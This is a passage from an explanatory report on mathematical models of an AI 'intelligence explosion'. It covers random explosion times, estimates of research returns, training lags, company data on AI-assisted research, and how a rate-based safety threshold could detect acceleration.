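With random waits, we add up their expected lengths instead. In a Good process the expected wait after $k$ ideas is $1/q_k$. If $\ell$ is positive, the sum is

$$\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{1}{q_k}=\frac{1}{q_0}\left(1+e^{-\ell}+e^{-2\ell}+\cdots\right)=\frac{1}{q_0(1-e^{-\ell})}$$

Let $\zeta$ be the total of all the waits. Because its mean is this finite sum, $\zeta$ is finite with probability 1, so the process explodes with probability 1.

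It remains to show that there is no explosion if the expected waits add up to infinity. For an exponential wait $\tau_k$ with rate $q_k$, the average of $e^{-\tau_k}$ is $1/(1+1/q_k)$. The waits are independent, so the averages multiply:

$$E\left[e^{-\zeta}\right]=\prod_{k\ge0}\frac{1}{1+1/q_k}\le\frac{1}{1+\sum_k 1/q_k}$$

The inequality holds because multiplying out the factors $1+1/q_k$ gives 1, plus the sum, plus other positive terms. If the sum is infinite, the right-hand side is zero. Since $e^{-\zeta}$ can't be negative, it is then zero with probability 1, so $\zeta$ is infinite. This argument applies to every pure birth process, including the Yule process, whose expected waits $1/(bn)$ have an infinite sum.

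If $\ell$ is zero or negative, the waits don't get shorter and their sum is infinite. Since $h$ is positive, $\ell$ has the same sign as $\varepsilon$, so the process explodes exactly when $\lambda>\beta$, or equivalently $r>1$. Li and colleagues prove that the same threshold applies when ideas vary in size, as long as the sizes are drawn independently from one distribution. The smooth equation also has this threshold, so chance affects when the process explodes but not whether it does.

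Ord derives the corresponding rule for steps whose lengths are not random, which he calls the Zeno condition. The steps must get shorter fast enough for their lengths to have a finite sum. The sum is infinite if the $n$th step has length $1/n$, but finite if it has length $1/n^{1.01}$. The size of each improvement matters only through its effect on later waits. If $\varepsilon=0$, ideas arrive at a constant rate, so they can't cause an explosion even if each one multiplies capability by a million.

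Growth can also accelerate without exploding. Suppose the rate is proportional to the logarithm of capability instead of a power of it. Because each idea multiplies capability, it adds a fixed amount to the rate, much as in the Yule process. The number of ideas then grows exponentially, and capability grows as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date. The explosion therefore depends on the rate following a power of capability indefinitely, and it would not happen if the rate leveled off.

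### Nineteen months, on average

Suppose that each idea doubles capability, $\varepsilon$ is 0.39 and the first expected wait is 4.5 months, the starting value that Chan and colleagues use. Each later expected wait is then $2^{-0.39}$, or about 0.763, times the one before it.

| Doubling | Expected wait (months) | Expected time since the start (months) | Capability relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
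| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 12.6 | 16 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512 |
| All | | 19.0 | Infinite |

The arrival rate starts at 2.7 a year and reaches 30 a year after nine doublings. Chan and colleagues add up the first nine waits and get about 17 months. Li and colleagues show that this total is the mean of a random time.

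The variance of an exponential wait is the square of its mean, so the variance of the explosion time is

$$\frac{4.5^2}{1-0.763^2}\approx 48$$

and its standard deviation is about 7 months. Li and colleagues also give the full distribution. With $w=e^{-\ell}$, the ratio of each expected wait to the last, it is

$$P(\zeta>t)=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{(-1)^k\,w^{k(k+1)/2}}{(1-w)(1-w^2)\cdots(1-w^k)}\,e^{-q_0t/w^k},\qquad D=\prod_{m\ge1}(1-w^m)$$

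In the example, the 5 to 95% range for the time to explosion is 9.7 to 31.9 months. The chance of an explosion within a year is 14%, and the chance that it takes more than three years is about 2%.

The wait for the first idea contributes 42% of the variance, and the waits for the first three together contribute 80%. A late explosion is therefore mostly the result of the first few ideas being slow to arrive, since the later waits are too short to add much delay.

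### A few large steps or many small ones

Smaller ideas must arrive more often to produce the same progress. In all of Li and colleagues' results in the table below, the logarithm of capability initially grows at the same average rate, equivalent to capability doubling every 4.5 months.

| Each idea multiplies capability by | First expected wait | Mean explosion time (months) | 5 to 95% range (months) | Chance within a year |
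|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2 days | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Almost zero |
| 1.1 | 19 days | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4.5 months | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 15 months | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

With 1% ideas, the 90% range is less than three months wide. With tenfold ideas it is more than four years wide, although the average pace at the start is the same. Many short waits average out, while a few long ones don't. The standard deviation divided by the mean is

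$$\sqrt{\frac{1-w}{1+w}}$$

which rises from 4% for 1% ideas to 65% for tenfold ones.

Larger steps make both very early and very late explosions more likely. This makes forecasting hard because nobody knows how large a typical idea is. The narrow range applies if thousands of small engineering improvements drive AI progress, and the wide one applies if progress depends on a few breakthroughs, such as reasoning models.

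The explosion time varies even more when ideas differ in size. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given starting rate and mean explosion time, equal steps give the smallest spread. They also solve a case in which the logarithm of each step has an exponential distribution, which gives the explosion time a gamma distribution. If the first expected wait is again 4.5 months and the mean explosion time is 19 months, half of all ideas multiply capability by less than 1.7, and about one in eighteen multiplies it by more than ten. The standard deviation of the explosion time is then 9.2 months, compared with 7.0 months for equal steps.

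Even without randomness, the phrase "a doubling time of 4.5 months" is ambiguous. If it means that capability would double in 4.5 months at its initial growth rate, the smooth equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If it means that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, including the acceleration, the equation does so after 19.0 months. If it means that growth starts at $1/4.5$, or 22% a month, the equation does so after 11.5 months. Comparing dates from different papers therefore requires checking which meaning applies in each.

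### Forecasting the time left

As the explosion approaches, the uncertainty about its date shrinks in absolute terms but not relative to the time left, even if the forecaster knows every parameter exactly.

To see why, suppose that $n$ equal ideas have arrived. All future rates are then $e^{n\ell}$ times as high as they were at the start, and all future waits are shorter by the same factor, so the rest of the process is a sped-up copy of the whole. Because exponential waits have no memory, this is true at any moment, not only right after an arrival.

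If each idea doubles capability, the time left averages 4.22 times the current expected wait, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 2.15 to 7.10 times that wait.

| Doublings so far | Current expected wait (months) | Mean time left (months) | 5 to 95% range (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 2.5 to 8.3 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 to 2.8 |

In each row, the upper limit is 3.3 times the lower one.

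Each day without a new idea moves the expected explosion date one day later. When an idea arrives, the date moves earlier by the expected wait for that idea, which is 4.5 months for the first one.

Li and colleagues use this result to ask when a response would have to start. Suppose a safety measure takes twelve months to prepare and must be ready before the explosion with 95% probability. Preparation must then begin while the expected doubling time is at least $12/2.148$, or 5.6 months. In the example, the expected doubling time is 4.5 months at the outset, so it is already too late. A plan based on a calendar date could miss this, so tying the start to the current pace of progress is safer.

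### When the exponent is unknown

All these ranges assume that the forecaster knows $\varepsilon$. In the smooth equation, the time to explosion is $1/(\varepsilon g)$, where $g$ is the initial growth rate. If $g$ corresponds to a doubling every 4.5 months and $\beta$ is 1.01, the time to explosion is 16.7 months when $r$ is 1.39, but almost eleven years when $r$ is 1.05.

Small positive values of $\varepsilon$ therefore matter a great deal. If $\varepsilon$ might lie anywhere near zero, averaging the waiting time over its possible values involves the integral

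$$\int_0^a\frac{d\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}=\infty$$

The mean time to explosion is then infinite, even if we know that $\varepsilon$ is positive and an explosion is therefore certain. Li and colleagues also prove this for the random process, and show that at long times the chance that the explosion has not yet happened roughly halves when the elapsed time doubles.

They illustrate this with a distribution for $r$ that matches one published 90% interval, from 0.73 to 2.09. It gives a 74% chance that $r$ exceeds 1. If it does, the median time to explosion in the smooth equation is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. When $r$ is known and each idea doubles capability, the explosion is unlikely to take even three years, so nearly all of the very late dates come from not knowing the exponent. The median is a much better summary than the mean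 here.

### Rising, constant and falling rates

The sign of $\varepsilon$ also determines whether new arrivals form a stationary process. The table compares three values of $\varepsilon$, again assuming that each idea doubles capability and that the first expected wait is 4.5 months.

| | $\varepsilon=0.39$ | $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon=-0.39$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time for 5 arrivals | 14 months | 23 months | 42 months |
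| Expected time for 10 arrivals | 18 months | 45 months | 17 years |
| Rate after 10 arrivals | 40 a year | 2.7 a year | One every 5.6 years |

When the exponent $\varepsilon$ is zero, the arrivals are a Poisson process with a constant rate. A positive exponent makes the rate rise with each arrival. A negative exponent makes it fall, but capability still grows without limit, at a declining percentage rate.

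In this model, new AI systems arrive at a constant rate when $r=1$, even if AI does all of the research, because each gain in research labour exactly offsets the greater difficulty of the next idea.

An exact balance between $\lambda$ and $\beta$ would be a coincidence, but a record of arrivals can look stationary without one. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and each idea doubles capability, twenty arrivals raise the rate by only 15%.

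Companies could also create the balance by moving effort away from capabilities research. If they divert a constant half of the automated workforce, every wait becomes $2^{1.40}$, or 2.64, times as long at the central value of $\lambda$. The mean explosion time in the example rises from 19 to 50 months, but the explosion still happens. To hold the arrival rate constant, the diverted share must keep growing with capability. Li and colleagues calculate that it would have to be 47% at ten times today's capability and 85% at a thousand times. They also give an example in which such a policy prevents the explosion, but the ability to oversee AI systems keeps falling further behind the systems' capabilities.

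An exploding Good process is nearly stationary on an unusual clock. If we measure time by the logarithm of the time left, the average density of arrivals is almost constant near the explosion. For the worked example, it is

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ell}\approx 8.5$$

arrivals for each tenfold reduction in the time left. About as many ideas therefore arrive between one month and three days before the end as between three days and seven hours before it.

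This resembles Davidson's choice to count research effort in percentage steps, but a forecaster can measure research effort from past data, whereas the time left before the explosion is known only once it has happened. The end of the process also shouldn't be taken literally, because three days before the explosion new ideas arrive less than a day apart on average, while a large training run takes months.

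### What the model assumes

Li and colleagues state that the dates they calculate illustrate the theorems and are "not forecasts of AI development". The exponent in the process is constant, and the ideas are independent and all improve capability. The process leaves out setbacks, compute and data. The size of an idea is a free parameter with no direct counterpart in the data. Li and colleagues prove that a fixed delay between finding an idea and using it prevents the explosion in the versions of the model they study.

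The growth equation also assumes that AI systems already do all the research. We can relax this by adding a constant amount of human labour, $H$, so that $E=H+kA$. If $s$ is the AI systems' share of the total, a 1% rise in $A$ increases effective labour by about $s$%. It therefore changes the percentage growth rate by about $\lambda s-\beta$ percent, and growth speeds up only when

$$s>\frac{\beta}{\lambda}=\frac{1}{r}$$

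With the central estimates, this share is 72%. Below that share, each improvement in AI adds to the research workforce, but too little to offset how much harder the next idea is to find, so progress slows unless companies also hire more people.

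## Evidence on whether existing systems speed up the next ones

The 72% threshold assumes a returns parameter of 1.39. Chan and colleagues derived that value from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). That paper used data on human researchers, and nobody has yet observed AI research done without them.

### Estimating the returns parameter

Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. In each field they compared research effort with software efficiency, which measures how little computation a program needs to reach a given level of performance. If effort doubles and efficiency quadruples, $r$ is 2. They had no direct record of effort, so they counted published papers.

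The central estimates of $r$ range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1. If $r$ is below 1, progress would slow down even with full automation.

Paper counts miss ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" used in language models, which came largely from computer vision. If the missing research grew more slowly than the research in the count, the true $r$ is higher than the estimate. But Chan and colleagues point out that growth in compute biases the estimate upward. Compute grew rapidly over the same years, and some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only at large scale, so the same research would have achieved less with compute held fixed.

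Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. If software efficiency $A$ grows at a constant percentage rate, the growth equation requires $\lambda$ times the growth rate of research input to equal $\beta$ times the growth rate of efficiency. Therefore

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{g_A}{g_F}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of efficiency and $g_F$ that of research input. Compute spending grew 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and efficiency threefold. In logarithms these rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. With a weight of about two-thirds on compute, its approximate share of research spending, the formula gives

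$$r\approx\frac{1.1}{0.67\times1.3+0.33\times0.85}\approx0.96$$

This estimate is just below the threshold, and small errors in the inputs would be enough to put the true value above it. For instance, efficiency may have grown faster than outsiders think if they overestimated the compute that models used, as Kaplan says they did for Claude.

A larger problem for both methods is that researchers and compute grew together in the past, but in an explosion driven by software alone, only the number of AI researchers would grow quickly. If research input is $L^{1/3}K^{2/3}$, where $L$ is labour and $K$ is the compute available for experiments, doubling labour alone raises research input by 26%, and the effective value of $r$ is a third of the estimate. After this correction, all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall below 1, and the upper ends of the three intervals fall to 0.70, 0.90 and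 1.07. If labour can't replace experiments at all, compute eventually limits progress, whatever the value of $r$.

The correction could be too large, since AI researchers might learn more from small experiments, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

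Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments instead of more statistics on past data. One experiment would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare what they discover. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, but this is expensive because a full answer requires a frontier training run. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

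Even a precise estimate from past data might not apply after automation. Economists developed the growth equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply that number by thousands. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts years of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

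### How the waiting time depends on the estimate

The first row below is the earlier result from Li and colleagues, and the other two rows use the same method. All three assume that $\beta$ is 1.01, capability initially doubles every 4.5 months, AI does all the research, and compute is not a constraint.

| 90% interval for $r$ | Chance that $r$ exceeds 1 | Median time to explosion if it does | Chance of more than ten years if it does |
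|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 to 2.09 | 74% | 17 months | 7% |
| 0.38 to 2.71 | 51% | 13 months | 7% |
| 1.07 to 3.21 | 97% | 7 months | 1% |

Even if $r$ is known to exceed 1, the expected waiting time is infinite in every row, because values of $r$ just above 1 produce extremely long waits. In the first row, the chance of waiting more than $t$ months approaches $8.7/t$ for large $t$. Waits of 10 to 100 years add about 20 months to the mean, waits of 100 to 1,000 years add another 20, and each further tenfold range adds the same amount.

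The mean can be infinite even with little probability near 1. In the last row, the median is only seven months, but the mean is still infinite.

### Training takes months

The growth equation lets each improvement speed up research immediately. In practice, a new model has to be trained before it can help, and according to Chan and colleagues a training run can take three months or more. Li and colleagues add a lag $D$ between an improvement and its effect on the research workforce:

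$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A(t)^{1-\beta}\bigl(kA(t-D)\bigr)^{\lambda}$$

The researchers at work today are the AI systems that existed $D$ months ago. Substituting $B=A^{\beta}$ gives a simpler equation, in which $C$ is a constant:

$$\frac{dB}{dt}=C\,B(t-D)^{r}$$

For the next $D$ months, the right-hand side depends only on past values of $B$, which are all finite, so $B$ is still finite when those months end. The same argument applies to each later period of $D$ months, so capability never reaches infinity, however large $r$ is.

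Randomness doesn't change this, because capability at the start of each period of length $D$ caps the arrival rate of ideas during that period, so only finitely many arrive.

Growth can still be very fast. In the long run, the logarithm of capability is multiplied by $r$ in each lag, so it doubles every

$$D\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln r}$$

months. With a three-month lag and $r=1.39$, this is about 6.4 months. Once this pattern has set in, a system that has improved tenfold would reach a factor of 100 after 6.4 months, 10,000 after 13 months and 100 million after 19. A policymaker would hardly be reassured to learn that this is not technically an explosion.

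The result holds only if every improvement goes through the lag. Ord notes that one round of improvement can take from decades, for a new generation of chipmaking technology, to seconds, for changes to the software around a model. He thinks the fastest loops would soon stop producing gains if the model itself stayed the same.

The lag could also shrink. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so AI could progressively speed them up. Suppose that the first round takes three months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the rounds together then take

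$$\frac{3}{1-0.9}=30\text{ months}$$

and the explosion is possible again. But if no round can take less than a week, the process reaches that limit after about 25 rounds and 28 months. A single line of successive systems would have sped up from 4 arrivals a year to 52, and would then continue at a constant rate.

Ord considers it very likely that each round has some minimum time. He also distinguishes the time per round from the time capability takes to double. If training always takes three months but each new model is a larger improvement than the last, capability doubles faster and faster while new models still arrive four times a year. Counting systems would therefore not reveal this kind of feedback.

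### Limits on the rate and on capability

Chan and colleagues accept that $r$ must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. A cap on the arrival rate would also prevent an explosion. Suppose that each idea doubles capability and the rate starts at 2.7 a year, as in the earlier example, but can't exceed 12 a year. The rate reaches that limit after six ideas, which takes about 15 months on average. After that, ideas arrive as a Poisson process with a constant rate, but capability still grows about 4,000-fold in a typical year.

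If capability itself has a limit, new systems might keep arriving without being much better than the old ones. Ord lists several possible limits, including the best performance achievable with silicon chips or neural networks, and gaps in the training data. He finds it plausible that progress during an explosion would first speed up as AI takes over research, then continue at a fast but constant percentage rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

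Progress may also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which total compute is the sum of the amounts used by two necessary processes. If both use the same amount and AI reduces one to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles. Any further gain has to come from the other process.

For these reasons, a few generations of faster progress can't establish that the acceleration will last. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, includes the same caution.

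### Separating feedback from growing compute

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an equation that keeps feedback and outside growth apart:

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=\phi(F)\,\bigl(xK(t)\bigr)^{\eta}$$

Capability $F$ runs from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. $K(t)$ is a company's total compute, $x$ is the share it uses to improve capability, and $\eta$ describes how strongly more compute speeds up research. $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of research with a model of capability $F$. Compute grows on a fixed path regardless of $F$, so only $\phi(F)$ represents feedback.

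In Gan's main scenario, getting from 0 to 1 takes 18 months. Research productivity rises tenfold over that period, compute doubles every six months, and $\eta$ is one-half. The other rows below show the solutions with either kind of growth turned off.

| Research productivity | Compute | Months from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | Doubles every six months | 18 |
| Rises tenfold | Fixed | 32 |
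| Fixed | Doubles every six months | 30 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 81 |

Feedback alone and compute growth alone each shorten the 81 months to about 30, so an observer who knew only the total time couldn't tell which had caused the speedup.

In logarithms the equation is a sum:

$$\log\frac{dF}{dt}=\log\phi(F)+\eta\log x+\eta\log K$$

Estimating each term by regression is difficult because capability and compute have both risen steadily. A strong effect of capability and a weak effect of compute can fit the data as well as the reverse. The most useful evidence would come from periods when a company's compute stopped growing while its models kept improving, or from companies with similar models and very different amounts of compute.

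Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The equation also treats compute as external, although better AI systems earn revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a separate economic loop and expect it to be slower than AI's effect on research. They note that AI companies' budgets still come largely from outside investors.

### A rough test of the feedback loop

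Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether feedback is currently strong enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its three links, and it must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

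One estimate puts the return to research at 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Capability rises by about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when the logarithm of training efficiency rises by 1. Each additional point must therefore increase research effort by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

To see how much it actually does, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the earlier date found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The gain per point is then

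$$\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx 0.087$$

or about 9%, which makes the strength of the loop 0.56. Staff would have had to become about twelve times as productive to reach the threshold.

The figure of four is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineering is only one part of research. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR reported gains ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling would be only 4% per point.

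The conclusion depends on the return to research, however. At Chan and colleagues' central value of 1.39, the required gain is 11% per point, but at 1.8 the reported 9% would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect per point is increasing, so an average over 16 points may understate the contribution of the newest models.

A feedback loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up progress. If its strength stayed at 0.56, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow $1/(1-0.56)$, or about 2.3, times as fast as it would from outside inputs alone. The long-run rate of a Hawkes process with a branching ratio of 0.56 exceeds its background rate by the same factor. Existing systems can therefore account for more than half of the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

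### What companies have measured

AI companies have better data on their own research, but most of the figures they publish describe how much they use AI. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in its research organisation. If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, agents would supply 76% of research labour, slightly more than the 72% at which progress starts to accelerate in the growth equation with $r=1.39$. If it were worth half as much, their share would be 61%, too low for progress to accelerate. To reach the 72% threshold, an agent-workday would have to be worth about 84% of a human one.

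Running time doesn't measure this value, because an agent can spend hours on an approach that fails. OpenAI also reported that compute had grown over the same period and that human steering remained important.

Anthropic's AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Chan and colleagues also cite a broader measure, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that work had taken up 26% of people's time and now took none, they could do the rest about 35% faster. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the remaining 74%, or smaller, if AI mostly took over tasks that were already quick.

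Neither company's figures show how much later its next model would have arrived without AI. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

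A steady index is evidence against a large net acceleration, but it doesn't rule out feedback. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI assistance may be keeping progress from slowing. Because the index measures capability, it also can't show whether Google is training new models more often.

On 29 November, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. This may reflect a change since October, but the two statements could also both be true, because AI can contribute a large part of each improvement while the overall rate of improvement stays the same. The interview is weaker evidence than the index because it includes no measurement of the effect, though Kavukcuoglu can see internal results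 that outsiders can't.

The time between successive rounds of improvement would be a more direct measurement. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report it, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. These reports would show whether the rounds are getting shorter, and records of compute and staff would show whether growing inputs could explain the change.

### A threshold on the rate of improvement

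AI companies have set capability thresholds that trigger stricter safety measures, but the thresholds differ between companies and often depend on private tests. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a common threshold for automated AI research that depends on the observed rate of progress. An evaluator would measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. The evaluator would not have to work out how much of the research AI did, but a sudden increase in compute could also break the trend.

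Frequent releases make it difficult to detect a speedup from one model to the next. Suppose that the normal trend is 14 points a year on a capability index and that each model's score has a standard error of one point, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.4. If a company releases one model a year, doubling the pace of progress raises the expected jump between models from 14 points to 28, which is easy to see. With monthly releases, it raises the expected jump only from 1.2 points to 2.3, an increase smaller than the standard error of 1.4.

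Converting each monthly jump into a yearly rate doesn't help, because it also multiplies the error by twelve. The estimate would be 14 points a year, with a standard error of 17.

More releases also mean more tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a company with one release a year has a 5% chance of a false alarm that year. At 14 releases a year, roughly Anthropic's recent pace, the chance of at least one is 51%. A stricter test would reduce false alarms but make a real acceleration even harder to detect. And if the evaluator recalculates the baseline after every release, a gradual acceleration can become part of the baseline, so the test may miss it.

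An evaluator could avoid most of these problems by comparing the best available model at fixed dates, such as every six months. The expected gain over six months would be 7 points at the normal pace and 14 at double the pace, a difference of five standard errors. The number of releases between those dates would no longer affect the comparison, but the evaluator might need up to six months to notice that progress had sped up. Including models that companies use internally before release would shorten that delay.
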